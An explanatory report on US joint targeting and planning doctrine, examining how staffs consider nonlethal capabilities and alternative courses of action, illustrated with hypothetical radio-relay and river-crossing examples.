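# Nonlethal capabilities and multiple courses of action in US joint targeting, and what automation does to them

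## What are joint targeting and joint planning, and how binding is their doctrine?

Joint targeting is the process by which US forces from more than one military service select targets, rank them and match a response to each. The response can be a bomb or a missile, but it can also be a jamming signal, a cyber operation or a radio broadcast. Under joint doctrine, the military's written guidance on how the services operate together, staffs should consider both kinds. Joint planning is the wider process of working out how a force will accomplish a whole mission, usually by comparing several possible courses of action. Staff officers have long done most of this comparison themselves, but software now does a growing part of it, above all the Maven Smart System, a platform for intelligence, targeting and command that the company Palantir mainly built for the Pentagon. Whether staffs still consider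 alternatives when software proposes the match depends partly on what the doctrine calls for and how binding it is.

For targeting, the main text is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60*, which outsiders can read in its 2018 edition.

### Targets, effects, fires and capabilities

The Joint Chiefs of Staff define a target as "an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary" and that a staff is considering for some kind of action. It may be a facility, a person, an organization, a piece of equipment or something virtual. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) includes a US reservation that the United States defines the word less broadly than the alliance does. Because the American definition requires a tie to an adversary, it excludes neutral civilians, even when a force wants to change what they do.

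An effect is "a change in the physical or behavioral state" of a target or of the system it belongs to. For example, a radar may be wrecked, or its crew may switch it off out of fear. The Joint Chiefs offer commanders nine sample verbs for the effects they want, and only one, "destroy," necessarily means physical destruction. The others are deny, disrupt, delay, suppress, neutralize, corrupt, usurp and influence.

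Fires are the use of weapons or other actions to create a lethal or nonlethal effect on a target, but the term is not always used this way. The Joint Targeting School's student guide (2017) refers to synchronizing "joint fires, as well as nonlethal capabilities", as if nonlethal capabilities were not fires. Capability is the broadest of the four terms and covers any means of affecting a target.

A nonlethal capability is any means meant to create an effect without killing or physical destruction. Examples include jammers that can silence a radar, cyber operations, leaflets, broadcasts and talks with local leaders. Nonlethal weapons are a small part of this category. They are devices such as rubber bullets and dazzlers (bright lights that temporarily overwhelm a person's vision), and forces use them mostly to stop or repel people at fairly close range.

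The Joint Chiefs illustrate the mix of lethal and nonlethal means with an operation in the Sami Ghar mountains of Afghanistan in September 2003. Before the attack, civil affairs and information teams broadcast radio messages telling friendly civilians to avoid the area, handed out posters and met local leaders. On the night of September 16 an AC-130 gunship struck, killing eight fighters by the military's assessment, and teams followed with aid packages, medical help and rebuilding. The nonlethal means prepared for the lethal strike and dealt with its aftermath, and nobody in the account considers using them instead. Under the Joint Chiefs' definition, the civilians who heard the broadcasts were not a target.

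### Who does what

The joint force commander sets the objectives, the priorities among targets and the limits on action against them. The components under the commander, which are the air, land, maritime and other parts of the force, develop and nominate targets and supply the means of acting on them.

The commander's staff is organized into numbered directorates. Intelligence (J-2) guides collection and analysis and helps identify the targets whose loss would most hurt the enemy. Operations (J-3) runs current operations and normally organizes the joint fires element, if the commander sets one up to coordinate the work. Plans (J-5) prepares for operations further ahead. The staff judge advocate, the command's lawyer, advises on the law of war and on the rules of engagement, the directives that limit when and how a force may attack. The commander makes the final decision.

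Planning sets the goals that all these people work toward. A planning staff starts with a mission, works through candidate courses of action, and ends with one approved plan or order. The Joint Targeting School defines a course of action as "a potential way" to accomplish the assigned mission. It sets out who acts, where, when and for what purpose across a whole operation. One way of acting on one target is better called an engagement option, though software makers often call a single strike a "course of action" too.

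Targeting begins during planning, before any fighting, and continues through execution. The Joint Chiefs warn staffs not to let it become disconnected from the plan. Staffs should focus on creating effects that serve the commander's objectives "rather than simply servicing a list of targets", and should not let the availability of a particular weapon drive the choice.

### The six phases of the joint targeting cycle

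Staffs repeat the cycle throughout an operation and may work on several phases at once.

1. Commander's objectives, targeting guidance and intent. The commander explains what the operation is for, sets targeting priorities and states which actions components may take. The staff also settles how it will later measure success.
2. Target development and prioritization. Analysts study the enemy as a set of connected systems, pick out the parts that matter most and build a file on each. Components then nominate targets for a priority list.
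3. Capabilities analysis. Staffs compare the available capabilities, lethal and nonlethal, with the target's vulnerabilities and estimate what each would do.
4. Commander's decision and force assignment. Components bring that analysis together with the forces, sensors and weapons actually on hand, and give units their tasks.
5. Mission planning and force execution. Units plan their tasks in detail and carry them out.
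6. Combat assessment. Staffs judge whether the action created the desired effect, which can take days, weeks or months to become clear. If it did not, the force can engage the target again or try another method.

### From nomination to the priority list

To assess an early-warning radar in an enemy's air defense network, for example, analysts start with the network as a whole. They ask how much the radar contributes to it and how quickly the enemy could repair or replace the radar. They also look for what targeteers call cushion, the amount of disruption a target can absorb and still function.

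If the radar looks worth the effort, it becomes a "target development nomination", which is only a request for more work. An analyst opens an electronic folder for the intelligence, operational and legal information about the radar. Once the folder meets an intermediate standard and passes the command's quality checks, the radar joins the candidate target list.

If the radar might also serve civilian air traffic, the commander can ask the intelligence agencies to vet it. Vetting is optional, and the Joint Chiefs state explicitly that the agencies' answer does not restrict a commander's authority to engage. Validation is a standard step, in which a board or similar body checks the radar against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. If the radar passes, it goes on the joint target list, or on the restricted target list if conditions apply, such as a ban on cluster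 munitions or a requirement to coordinate with a national agency first. Hospitals, schools and other protected sites belong on a separate no-strike list, which is not a target list.

Target nomination in the strict sense happens only at this stage. A component proposes the radar for action in a set period, such as that of one air tasking order. The component might be a land force whose helicopters need to fly past the radar. Staffs merge the components' proposals into a draft "joint integrated prioritized target list". The air component normally does the drafting, with liaison officers from the other components. The draft may hold more targets than the force can handle, so the drafters mark a cut line where they expect resources to run out. The line is an estimate, so a target above it may be passed over if something more urgent turns up, and one below it may still be attacked. The joint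 force commander, or a delegate, approves the list, and the components receive it.

By that point the commander has approved a target, backed by the nominating component's reasoning about the effect it wants. The comparison of means comes next in the cycle's numbered order, but the process already favors using the air component. Components put targets on this list intending the air component to engage them, and the approved list feeds the master air attack plan.

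### Deliberate and dynamic targeting

The radar example describes deliberate targeting, which handles known targets that the staff has time to plan against. Some of these targets are scheduled for action at a fixed time. Others are on call, meaning the plan is ready and the force waits for the target to appear. Dynamic targeting handles targets of opportunity, usually within the current 24 hours. These include known targets that were not on the current list and unexpected ones. Staffs work through six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) at the speed the situation requires.

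Whether targeting is deliberate or dynamic depends on timing rather than the nature of the target. The same radar could be subject to deliberate targeting on Monday and to dynamic targeting on Thursday, after a truck has moved it somewhere new.

The Joint Chiefs apply the same general intelligence standards to deliberate and dynamic targets, but accept that the file on a dynamic target may be less detailed. A dynamic target counts as fully developed once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements for acting on it. For time-sensitive targets, such as mobile ballistic missiles, the commander sets criteria beforehand, and components plan and rehearse the engagement. A staff can therefore consider lethal and nonlethal alternatives for a fleeting target before anyone has found it, provided the commander foresaw that kind of target. When a target is wholly unexpected,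 the staff has to compare the alternatives in the time that is left.

### From "authoritative" to "official advice"

In the preface to the 2018 edition, the Joint Chiefs called their guidance "authoritative" and told commanders to follow it unless they judged that "exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise". The position changed on January 1, 2019. According to a notice on *Joint Doctrine Home*, a public web page of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, joint doctrine now "constitutes official advice", and "the judgment of the commander is paramount in all situations". The model preface in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Development and Revision Process* (2025), the manual for people who write joint publications, uses the same wording.

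Both versions leave the final decision to the commander. Under the 2018 wording, commanders were to follow the doctrine unless circumstances were exceptional. The newer wording drops that condition, so a commander can skip a step in an ordinary situation if they judge it better to do so. Some of the older tone remains in the 2025 manual, where a sample letter from the Chairman still describes doctrine as "authoritative guidance", alongside an expectation that commanders will adapt it to circumstances.

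How binding the doctrine is also depends on its verbs. Much of the 2018 text uses "should". For instance, all targets except unanticipated ones "should flow from deliberate targeting". The text also uses "must", notably where a target has to comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are binding in their own right. Legal duties to take precautions in attack also bind commanders, whatever doctrine advises. In their model instructions for revising a publication, the Joint Chiefs now tell writers to minimize "directive terms such as must, shall, and will". A softer verb in a newer edition may therefore reflect house style and reveal little about how important the writers consider a step.

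Such advice still carries weight within the military. Each task on the Universal Joint Task List, an official menu of tasks for planning, training and readiness reporting, has a joint publication as its primary source. Joint force commanders must use that menu when they draw up their own lists of essential tasks. A commander can also make advice binding by writing it into an order. For example, when a headquarters restricts what a force may do to a target, nobody may exceed the restriction without that headquarters' approval. An order to examine nonlethal alternatives would bind a staff in the same way.

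### Which editions outsiders can read

Much of what the public knows about this doctrine comes from freedom-of-information requests. The Joint Staff released the joint targeting publication in 2013 after Micah Zenko, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, filed a request, according to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*. The 2018 edition is in the Pentagon's freedom-of-information reading room. The 2020 edition of the planning doctrine, *Joint Publication 5-0*, is also public.

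Neither is safe to quote as current. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a chart dated March 25, 2025, lists both publications as in force, but opening them requires a military access card. The file name for 5-0 ends in "ch1", which suggests a formal change to the edition. The file name for 3-60 has no such ending, and the chart gives no edition dates, so that file could be the 2018 text or a complete replacement. Either publication may also have changed since the chart was issued, because the Joint Chiefs now plan on about 300 days for a full revision. Their model release notice for unclassified joint publications reads "not for public release", so a new edition could take effect without outsiders seeing it.

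The 2018 and 2020 texts are therefore evidence of what the Joint Chiefs asked of staffs in those years. The U.S. Army's *Army Targeting* (2023) is newer and publicly available, but it covers only one service, and joint doctrine normally takes precedence where the two conflict.

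## What does doctrine say about nonlethal capabilities?

In their 2018 targeting doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ask staffs to consider nonlethal capabilities whenever they work out how to act on a target, even if a lethal attack is allowed. They do not ask staffs to offer the commander a nonlethal option or to explain why they rejected one. Most of the guidance concerns phase 3 of the targeting cycle, capabilities analysis, in which a component's staff compares the available means with the target's weak points.

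The phase's stated purpose is to weigh how effective and efficient the available forces would be. Its "primary purpose" is slightly different: to use forces as efficiently as possible, by applying enough force to create the desired effect while limiting waste and collateral damage (unintended harm to people or property that are not lawful targets). This second wording presupposes some use of force.

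### The four steps, applied to a radio relay

Suppose an enemy brigade passes its orders through a radio relay on a hill outside a town. A local company runs the relay, and the town's ambulance service uses it too. The commander wants the brigade to lose the link for two days while friendly troops cross a river. The staff can think of four ways to do this: bombing the relay, jamming it from an aircraft, breaking into its control software, or asking the company to cut the brigade off.

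Target vulnerability analysis comes first. Staffs look for every aspect of the target they could act on to make it less useful to the enemy. They start from the "critical target elements" identified in phase 2, the parts that let the target perform its main function. A bomb can wreck the relay's equipment shelter, and noise can swamp its receiver. Its control software may accept commands from an intruder. The company also decides who may use the relay, a vulnerability that an analyst could easily miss by thinking of the relay only as a structure. The staff should also check for cushion, such as a second relay or a field telephone line. If the brigade has either, none of the four means will be enough alone.

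In the next step, capabilities assignment, a component commander assigns capabilities to these vulnerabilities. Each pairing of one means with one vulnerability is an "asset target interaction". The Joint Chiefs do not define the term in their glossary, but it is the doctrine's closest equivalent to an engagement option. The relay has four such interactions: a bomb against the shelter, a jammer against the receiver, a cyber operation against the software, and a request that relies on the company's control over access.

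Weaponeering also happens in this step, and the 2018 edition applies it to all capabilities. For the bomb, weaponeers work out the type, number and angle of fall. For the jammer, they work out the power, the distance and how many hours the aircraft must stay overhead. For the cyber operation, they need to know whether the intruder's access will last two days. The request is harder to fit in because the main text defines weaponeering as finding "the quantity" of a lethal or nonlethal means, and nobody can say how much of a request is needed. The glossary's looser definition mentions only the "specific means required", which a staff could meet by deciding who should ask and what they could offer.

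Feasibility assessment then removes the pairings that the force could not carry out. The Joint Chiefs give the example of an "unfeasible" pairing in which the weapon would work against the target, but the force has no authority for lethal action in that country and "would not receive approval for" it. By the same logic, a staff should find out whether the cyber operation could be approved before dropping it for lack of approval.

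Each option against the relay has its own requirements or risks. Bombing must comply with the law of war, and the Joint Chiefs list telecommunications among the facilities whose civilian use commanders must weigh carefully against the military advantage. Jamming could block friendly radios on nearby frequencies. The cyber operation requires coordination with US Cyber Command. The request requires permission to contact the company, and it must not reveal the river crossing to the brigade.

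The last step is the effects estimate. For each feasible pairing, the staff should identify the direct effect, the second-order effects that follow from it, and those further down the line. Collateral damage counts as a second-order effect. Higher-order effects include diplomatic trouble, bad publicity and the cost of rebuilding infrastructure after the war. For the relay, the results might look like this:

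| Means | Vulnerability | What could rule it out | Effects to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing | Equipment shelter | Expected civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain | The brigade and the ambulances lose the link until the company rebuilds; people nearby may die |
| Jamming | Receiver | Interference with friendly radios | The brigade and the ambulances lose the link, but only while the jammer is working |
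| Cyber operation | Control software | No access, or no prospect of approval | The brigade might lose the link while the ambulances keep it; the company may notice and restore service |
| Request to the company | Control over who uses the relay | No permission to make contact, or too great a risk of a leak | If the company agrees, the ambulances keep the link; the brigade may take revenge on the company |

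Bombing would probably cut the link for much longer than the commander needs. The request would do the least harm if it worked, but it is the least certain to work. A sensible staff might make the request and keep a jammer ready in case the company refuses. An asset target interaction covers only one means, so planners combine means in phase 4, when they assign forces.

The Joint Chiefs caution that each of these estimates applies only to the conditions it was made for, and that a fairly small difference in the target can change the result. A staff that had worked out the right jammer for this relay would therefore have to check its figures again before using them for the next one. The Joint Chiefs also caution that the estimates leave out some important matters, such as whether the aircraft would survive long enough to reach the target.

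### What staffs should do about nonlethal means

The broadest instruction is that "all target engagement types should be considered in capabilities analysis". The Joint Chiefs also tell planners and weaponeers not to "arbitrarily exclude" any capability that can create the desired effect. Their example is the capabilities of other government agencies, so the comparison should include a request that a diplomat carries to the relay company. The word "arbitrarily" still allows a planner to exclude the request for a reason, such as the time it would take, and the Joint Chiefs do not specify which reasons are good enough.

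Another instruction covers restricted targets, which a force may act on only within certain limits. The Joint Chiefs give the example of remote cell phone towers that the enemy uses but friendly forces also depend on. When a target is off limits to lethal attack, commanders "may consider" nonlethal capabilities. The Joint Chiefs add that the use of nonlethal means "should not be limited to the case where lethal capability use is restricted".

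This counters the easy habit of planning a strike first and looking at jammers or broadcasts only if the lawyers object. The Joint Chiefs likewise want staffs to consider nonlethal means throughout an operation, whatever the type of mission, though they accept that such means will dominate in humanitarian assistance or deterrence, where lethal action is normally very restricted. Even if nothing restricted an attack on the relay, the staff should still consider jamming it.

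None of this amounts to a general preference for nonlethal means. The Joint Chiefs call them "particularly desirable" where restraints already exist on weapons, tactics or levels of violence. They also warn that some nonlethal means need as much care as a strike on a sensitive target, because using them badly or at the wrong time can work against the commander's objectives.

The wording is also weak because in 2018 the Joint Chiefs wrote mostly of capabilities that create "nonlethal effects", which lethal weapons can also create. In their discussion of enemy networks, they explain that killing large numbers of fighters can have "the nonlethal effect of demoralizing" the rest. A staff officer who had considered only bombs could therefore truthfully report having considered nonlethal effects.

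The doctrine's examples are of little help to a staff choosing between lethal and nonlethal means, because none shows a staff comparing the two against the same target. The Sami Ghar operation, in which broadcasts and aid packages supported a gunship attack, appears beside the principle that target analysis "considers all possible means". Yet the account begins with a target that the task force had already prioritized "for a lethal strike". Two other examples rely mainly on nonlethal means. In one, officers meet the moderate leaders of an armed group to persuade it to stop attacking civilians. In the other, authorities seize a network's money and arrest its financiers, so that it can no longer pay its members. The Joint Chiefs use both examples to explain how effects spread over time.

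### Where the two kinds get different treatment

A bomb needs an exact place to land, so staffs record a "joint desired point of impact", a coded point with a measured latitude, longitude and elevation. For a nonlethal capability, they record a "nonlethal reference point", which identifies the target but need not correspond to a physical location or be measured by a certified analyst. Databases store both as aimpoints, so the two entries can look alike even though the joint desired point of impact is much more precise.

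The looser standard is reasonable because jamming does not require knowing an antenna's exact height, and a company's control over access to its network has no coordinates.

The difference in how planners predict effects matters more. For munitions, a technical group that serves all the military services develops models that predict how effective a weapon will be or how many a force will need. Weaponeers enter the target's size, shape and hardness, the damage they want and details of the delivery. The Joint Chiefs describe no comparable models for jamming, cyber operations or persuasion. In the previous edition, *Joint Targeting* (2013), the Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledged that weaponeering was "more developed to support munitions than nonlethal actions". The 2018 edition omits that sentence, but the models it describes are still for munitions.

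Doctrine has a similar gap on how to estimate unintended harm from nonlethal fires. For conventional lethal weapons, a separate instruction sets out a "repeatable process to generate casualty estimates", which trained and certified people normally carry out. If the expected harm exceeds the limits for the region, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President. For nonlethal fires, the Joint Chiefs ask targeteers, the specialists who guide the targeting cycle, to describe "the level and extent of collateral risk", such as diplomatic and public relations consequences, but refer to no set method for doing so.

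This could matter in the relay example. If jamming blocks the ambulance service's calls for two days, people may die even though nothing has exploded. The 2018 edition's new term "collateral effect" would cover the lost calls, but the process for estimating casualties applies to conventional lethal weapons. Staff officers would have to recognize the danger themselves and decide how to describe it.

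These differences can count for or against the bomb. A bomb requires more work and may have to wait for approval from Washington, which gives a busy staff a reason to consider other means. But the commander also receives a calculated probability of damage and a casualty estimate for the bomb, and perhaps only a paragraph of description for the jammer. A commander could reasonably find the bomb easier to judge, even when the jammer is the better choice.

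The imbalance continues in phase 4, when staffs prepare a summary file on each target for the planners who assign forces. This file should contain the results of the capabilities analysis, which for lethal means are several calculations of expected physical damage. For nonlethal means, the Joint Chiefs write only that targeting personnel "may also provide the projected effects of nonlethal applications". A jamming option could therefore pass all four steps of phase 3 and still be missing from the planners' file.

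Nonlethal means are also harder to assess. A first report on bomb damage is due one to two hours after the information arrives, while the effects of a cyber operation or an influence campaign can take months to show. The Joint Chiefs anticipate part of this problem and tell staffs not to make ease of assessment the main factor when choosing between direct effects and indirect ones, which are slower and harder to trace.

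### What is left of the steps in dynamic targeting

In dynamic targeting, staffs compare means in the fourth of the six steps, called "target". They check that the target is valid, match the available assets to the desired effect, carry out weaponeering and draw up engagement options. They then recommend one, and someone with the authority decides. The Joint Chiefs expect the staff to know at this point what assets are available from all components, so in principle the choice is still wide.

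Three of the four steps of capabilities analysis have a recognizable counterpart here:

- Capabilities assignment survives in the drawing up of engagement options.
- Feasibility assessment becomes a check of restrictions, such as the rules of engagement, the no-strike list and the boundaries between components.
- The effects estimate is narrower. Staffs must estimate collateral damage, and they also estimate environmental effects and the effects of hitting chemical, biological or radiological targets. Diplomatic consequences and public reaction are not on the list of what the step should produce.

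Target vulnerability analysis has no clear counterpart. Staffs do estimate a "window of vulnerability", but this is the length of time in which they can act on the target and does not help them decide which part of it to act on.

Suppose the brigade switches from the company's relay to one of its own, mounted on a truck that stops for 20 minutes at a time. The company can no longer help. A cyber operation is possible only if somebody has already found a way into the truck's equipment. Jamming depends on whether a jammer is close enough, and bombing on whether an armed aircraft is. All three options depend on preparation or luck, but armed aircraft are often waiting for targets like this one. If the commander had foreseen mobile relays, the staff could have planned a nonlethal response to them.

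The choice can narrow further when one aircraft carries both sensors and weapons. The Joint Chiefs note that such an aircraft may be able to complete all the steps itself, with "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process". The options are then likely to be limited to what the aircraft has on board.

The main human safeguard is the operations center director, the officer who monitors current operations for a component and normally selects the best available capability for a new target. Directors have to understand the capabilities of every component, including those that "can create nonlethal effects". When they advise on whether to divert forces to a new target, they should also weigh the consequences of taking no action, which the four steps of phase 3 do not mention. In the example that follows, however, the director chooses a lethal capability, an Army missile, against an antiaircraft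 threat that appears near a mission supporting ground troops.

### No minimum number of options and no written reasons

The 2018 edition sets no minimum number of options for a target. The closest it comes is in phase 4, where the component's targeting team will "normally require several possible weaponeering solutions", ranked by effectiveness. For the relay, "several" could mean three kinds of bomb, or one kind with three different fuzes. No rule requires any of the solutions to be nonlethal.

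Doctrine also doesn't require staffs to record why they rejected a nonlethal means. Two passages of the 2018 edition come close. In one, the Joint Chiefs ask planners to give the joint force commander a briefing that explains "the rationale behind the operational decisions and target selections". In the other, they recommend that the people who plan individual missions receive the reasoning behind their tasks. Both passages concern the option the staff chose, so planners could fully explain why they want to bomb the relay without mentioning the jammer.

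Alternatives come up again when planners find that they cannot create the desired effect. They tell the component commander, who may "seek different means". But this would probably not happen with a plan to bomb the relay, because the bomb would create the desired effect.

Other rules may be stricter than the joint publication. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3370.01B* (2016), an instruction on target development, sets detailed standards for target files and has separate annexes for five types of target. A headquarters can also order its staff to record rejected options, regardless of what the doctrine recommends.

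Without a written reason for each rejected means, nobody can tell later whether a staff considered jamming the relay and rejected it, or never thought of it. A commander checking how well the staff followed the doctrine would have to ask the people involved and rely on their memory. A fair objection to requiring written reasons is that a large operation has many targets, and staffs may not have time to write them. The Joint Chiefs already limit detailed weaponeering to prioritized targets because of the effort involved.

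### How the wording changed between 2002 and 2018

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine for Targeting* (2002) already covers "the full range of lethal and nonlethal application of force" and describes targeting as a process that allows staffs to test "multiple solution paths". But it still uses the language of attack, with commanders identifying important targets for "acquisition and attack". The matching phrase in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Targeting* (2007) ends in "attack or influence". The 2007 edition also added an appendix on capabilities analysis and force assignment, which the editors moved into the main chapters in 2013.

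The 2013 edition is the more helpful of the last two for a staff officer who is short of ideas. In it the Joint Chiefs give a nonlethal example for each type of target. A force might clear people out of a facility, detain an individual, seize equipment, reach a virtual target through cyberspace, or have an organization's business license revoked. This list is missing from the 2018 edition, and several other passages changed as well:

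| Subject | 2013 edition | 2018 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Types of engagement in capabilities analysis | All "must be accounted for" | All "should be considered" |
| Targets restricted from lethal attack | Commanders "should consider" nonlethal capabilities | Commanders "may consider" them |
| Weaponeering | For all lethal capabilities and some nonlethal ones | For all capabilities |
| Basis for selecting targets | The desired end state "rather than" the available ways and means | The commander's objectives "and the available ways and means" |
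| Targeteers' recommendation | An "objective assessment" of the most appropriate capability, "no matter the source" | An "assessment" of the most appropriate capability |
| Reasoning behind targets and pairings | The targeting process "documents" it | The targeting process "traces" it |
| Joint force commander's decision in phase 4 | May include approving "a particular way or ways" of engaging a target | Approves, rejects or modifies the draft list of targets |

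Some of these changes favor nonlethal means. Weaponeering now covers all of them, at least on paper. The 2018 edition also has a new discussion of how to estimate nonlethal effects, and its list of what makes a target vulnerable now includes nonphysical characteristics, such as those of cyberspace. (The editors seem to have added this in a hurry, because the text still promises six characteristics and then lists seven.)

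Other changes make the guidance looser. A staff that must account for every type of engagement has to be able to show how it dealt with each one, whereas a staff that should consider them can do so in a few seconds and leave no record. The softer verbs may reflect only house style, though.

The change to the commander's decision is harder to explain that way. In 2013 the Joint Chiefs called effects estimates essential to gaining the joint force commander's approval, which could cover how to engage a target. In the 2018 edition the joint force commander decides on the list of targets, while component commanders assign the capabilities. The joint force commander still states at the outset which actions components may take, and the board that coordinates targeting should include experts in all capabilities. But the officer who normally chooses the means now commands only part of the force. In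 the relay example, an air component commander has bombs and perhaps jammers available, but the cyber operation and the request to the company depend on people outside the component.

Even before this revision, *Integrating Lethal and Nonlethal Effects* (Salas, 2017), an article by a major at the Air Land Sea Application Center, argued that targeting methodology "has not caught up with current capabilities". At about the same time, the Joint Staff's training specialists dropped the distinction between lethal and nonlethal from the title of their best-practice paper. The 2016 edition was called "Targeting: Integration of Lethal and Nonlethal Actions", and its successor is the Joint Staff J7's *Integration and Synchronization of Joint Fires* (2018). The newer paper still covers "leveraging all capabilities across all domains", so the new title may only reflect the view that fires include both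 kinds.

### NATO and the air component

Under NATO's broader definition of a target, an allied staff in the relay example could treat the company itself as a target, because the force wants to change what the company does. The American definition excludes a neutral company, so persuading it is only a means of affecting the relay. The staff would make the same request of the company in either case. But a staff whose files are all about the adversary may more easily overlook an option that depends on a neutral party.

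The air component has its own cycle, the joint air tasking cycle, which produces each day's orders for aircraft. In an appendix to the 2018 edition, for which the Air Force was the lead agent, the Joint Chiefs call this cycle similar to deliberate targeting but not the same. Joint targeting can take place outside the air tasking cycle, and some of it happens in peacetime. The air tasking cycle also has fixed time horizons, while the length of the joint targeting cycle can vary with the situation. At least five daily orders for aircraft are usually in progress at once, from the one under assessment to the one for 72 hours ahead.

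Staff compare the means of acting on a target in the third of the air tasking cycle's six stages, "weaponeering and allocation", after the joint force commander has approved the list of targets. Targeting personnel "quantify the expected results of actions against prioritized targets", and planners use the results to build the air plan. The description of this stage does not mention nonlethal means. Staff who follow it can still consider them, but they have to do so before the deadline for the next air tasking order, and they have to quantify the likely result of jamming a relay or talking to its owner.

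## When must a commander be given several courses of action?

Doctrine calls for a planning staff to develop and compare several courses of action for crossing the river before the commander chooses one. This happens before anyone nominates the radio relay as a target. Doctrine does not clearly call for the staff to develop and compare several courses of action again before each strike.

The 2020 edition of Joint Publication 5-0, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Planning*, lists seven planning steps: planning initiation, mission analysis, course of action development, analysis and wargaming, comparison, approval, and the writing of a plan or order. The Joint Chiefs define the process as one in which staffs "develop, analyze, and compare alternative" courses and select the best. This definition implies more than one course but gives no number. Staffs can also return to an earlier step when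 a later one reveals a problem.

### Mission analysis

Suppose a higher headquarters orders the joint force commander to open the road beyond the river to aid convoys within ten days, while the enemy brigade holds the far bank. In mission analysis, the staff works out which tasks the force must complete and separates facts from assumptions. It also lists the limits on the operation, which include constraints (things the force must do, such as keep the town's bridge standing) and restraints (things it must not do, such as fire into the town).

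This step produces a mission statement and the commander's guidance on the kinds of solution the staff should look for. Both can narrow the choice before the staff has drafted any courses. The essential tasks, those the force must complete for the mission to succeed, have to be the same in every course. If the staff makes "destroy the brigade" an essential task, that rules out a plan to persuade the brigade to withdraw. If the task is to stop the brigade from closing the road, the staff can still consider persuasion.

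### Developing the courses

For the river, the staff might develop these three courses:

- In the strike course, aircraft and artillery spend two days destroying the brigade's guns, command posts and radio links. Troops then cross at one site.
- In the blinding course, jamming, a cyber operation and a feint prevent the brigade from coordinating its defense while troops cross at two sites on the same night. Armed aircraft wait nearby in case the brigade recovers.
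- In the isolation course, troops cross far upstream, where nobody is defending the bank, and cut the brigade's supply road. The commander then offers the brigade a safe way out. The staff expects this to take nine days.

All three courses mix lethal and nonlethal means, as most real courses would, but in different proportions. The force would bomb the relay in the strike course and jam it in the blinding course. In the isolation course it might leave the relay alone so that the brigade's commander can receive the offer and order a withdrawal.

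One team can develop the courses in turn, or separate groups can each develop one at the same time. The Joint Chiefs note that separate groups may save time but need more people and are more likely to produce similar courses. Groups that cannot see each other's work cannot deliberately avoid duplicating it.

### The five validity tests

The staff should reject any course of action that fails any of five tests. Some results are provisional because the staff has not yet examined the courses in detail.

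| Test | What the course has to do | A river-crossing course that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Accomplish the mission within the commander's guidance | Troops cross, but the brigade can still shell the road |
| Feasible | Work with the time, space and resources available | The crossing needs three bridging units and the force has one |
| Acceptable | Be worth its cost and risk, and respect outside limits such as the rules of engagement | The force opens the road but loses too many troops to hold it |
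| Distinguishable | Differ sufficiently from the other courses | The strike course again, starting an hour later |
| Complete | Answer who, what, where, when, why and how | Troops cross, but nobody has planned how to supply them afterward |

The test that matters most for keeping real alternatives in front of a commander is whether the courses are distinguishable. The Joint Chiefs list the ways in which two courses should differ:

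- the focus or direction of the main effort
- the scheme of maneuver, meaning how the forces move and fight
- whether the main actions happen one after another or at the same time
- the primary mechanism for accomplishing the mission
- the task organization, meaning which units work together and under whom
- the use of reserves.

The strike and isolation courses differ on nearly all of these, but the list does not mention lethal versus nonlethal means. The closest item is the primary mechanism, since destroying a brigade and persuading it to leave are different mechanisms. A staff could still prepare three courses that all begin with heavy bombing, followed by a crossing in the north, in the south, or at both places at once. These would differ in main effort, maneuver and timing, and could reasonably pass the test without giving the commander a choice about whether to bomb.

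Changing the means used against a single target would not normally create a new course of action. If the staff took the strike course but jammed the relay instead of bombing it, the main effort, the maneuver and the reserves would all stay the same.

A staff can also add token courses that pass the tests but that nobody expects the commander to choose. The isolation course would pass all five tests even if its writers had made no real effort to work out what to offer the brigade.

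### Wargaming

The staff next analyzes each course separately, mainly by wargaming it. The game can be as simple as officers talking through the operation over a map. Some of them, usually led by the intelligence staff, play the enemy. The players work through the most important events, each as a friendly action, an enemy reaction and a friendly counteraction.

A wargame of the blinding course might start with troops bridging the river at night while an aircraft jams the relay. In reaction, the brigade's commander sends orders by motorcycle, and a reserve battalion sets off for one of the crossing sites. In the counteraction, the joint force commander sends the waiting armed aircraft to attack the battalion on the road.

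The staff would learn from this exchange that jamming may delay the brigade by only a few hours and that the armed aircraft have to be overhead before the battalion moves. The commander also needs to know in advance what report should trigger the attack, which planners call a decision point. The staff can add all of this to the course, so a mainly nonlethal course may come out of wargaming with a stronger lethal backup. Similarly, the strike course can gain a jammer if the game shows that aircraft cannot find all the brigade's radios.

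Staffs have to test each friendly course of action against the same enemy courses, normally including at least the most likely and the most dangerous. Suppose the officers playing the enemy had the brigade retreat when facing the strike course but counterattack when facing the blinding course. The strike course would look better only because it faced an easier opponent.

Under this rule, each extra course takes more staff time. Three friendly courses against two enemy courses require six games. If each game covers five events and each event takes half an hour, the staff needs 15 hours. Dropping one friendly course would save five hours, which is tempting when the deadline is near.

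The fairness of the game also depends on which enemy courses the staff has imagined. The isolation course works only if the brigade's commander accepts an offer. If both enemy courses involve fighting to the end, the officers playing the enemy will always refuse, and the staff will learn nothing about which offers might succeed. A red team, which challenges the staff's assumptions and is separate from the officers who play the enemy, could help. The 2017 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's planning doctrine, *Joint Planning*, added an appendix on such teams.

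### A weighted comparison

The staff compares the courses only after analyzing each one separately. A common technique is to choose criteria, weight them by importance, and score every course against each criterion. The staff then multiplies each score by the criterion's weight and adds up the results for each course.

The scores below are invented and run from 1 (poor) to 5 (good). The two columns of weights show how two commanders with different priorities might each divide ten points among the four criteria.

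| Criterion | Weight if speed comes first | Weight if civilians come first | Strike | Blinding | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety of friendly troops | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Protection of civilians | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Reliability | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| **Total if speed comes first** | | | **40** | 35 | 24 |
| **Total if civilians come first** | | | 31 | **35** | 33 |

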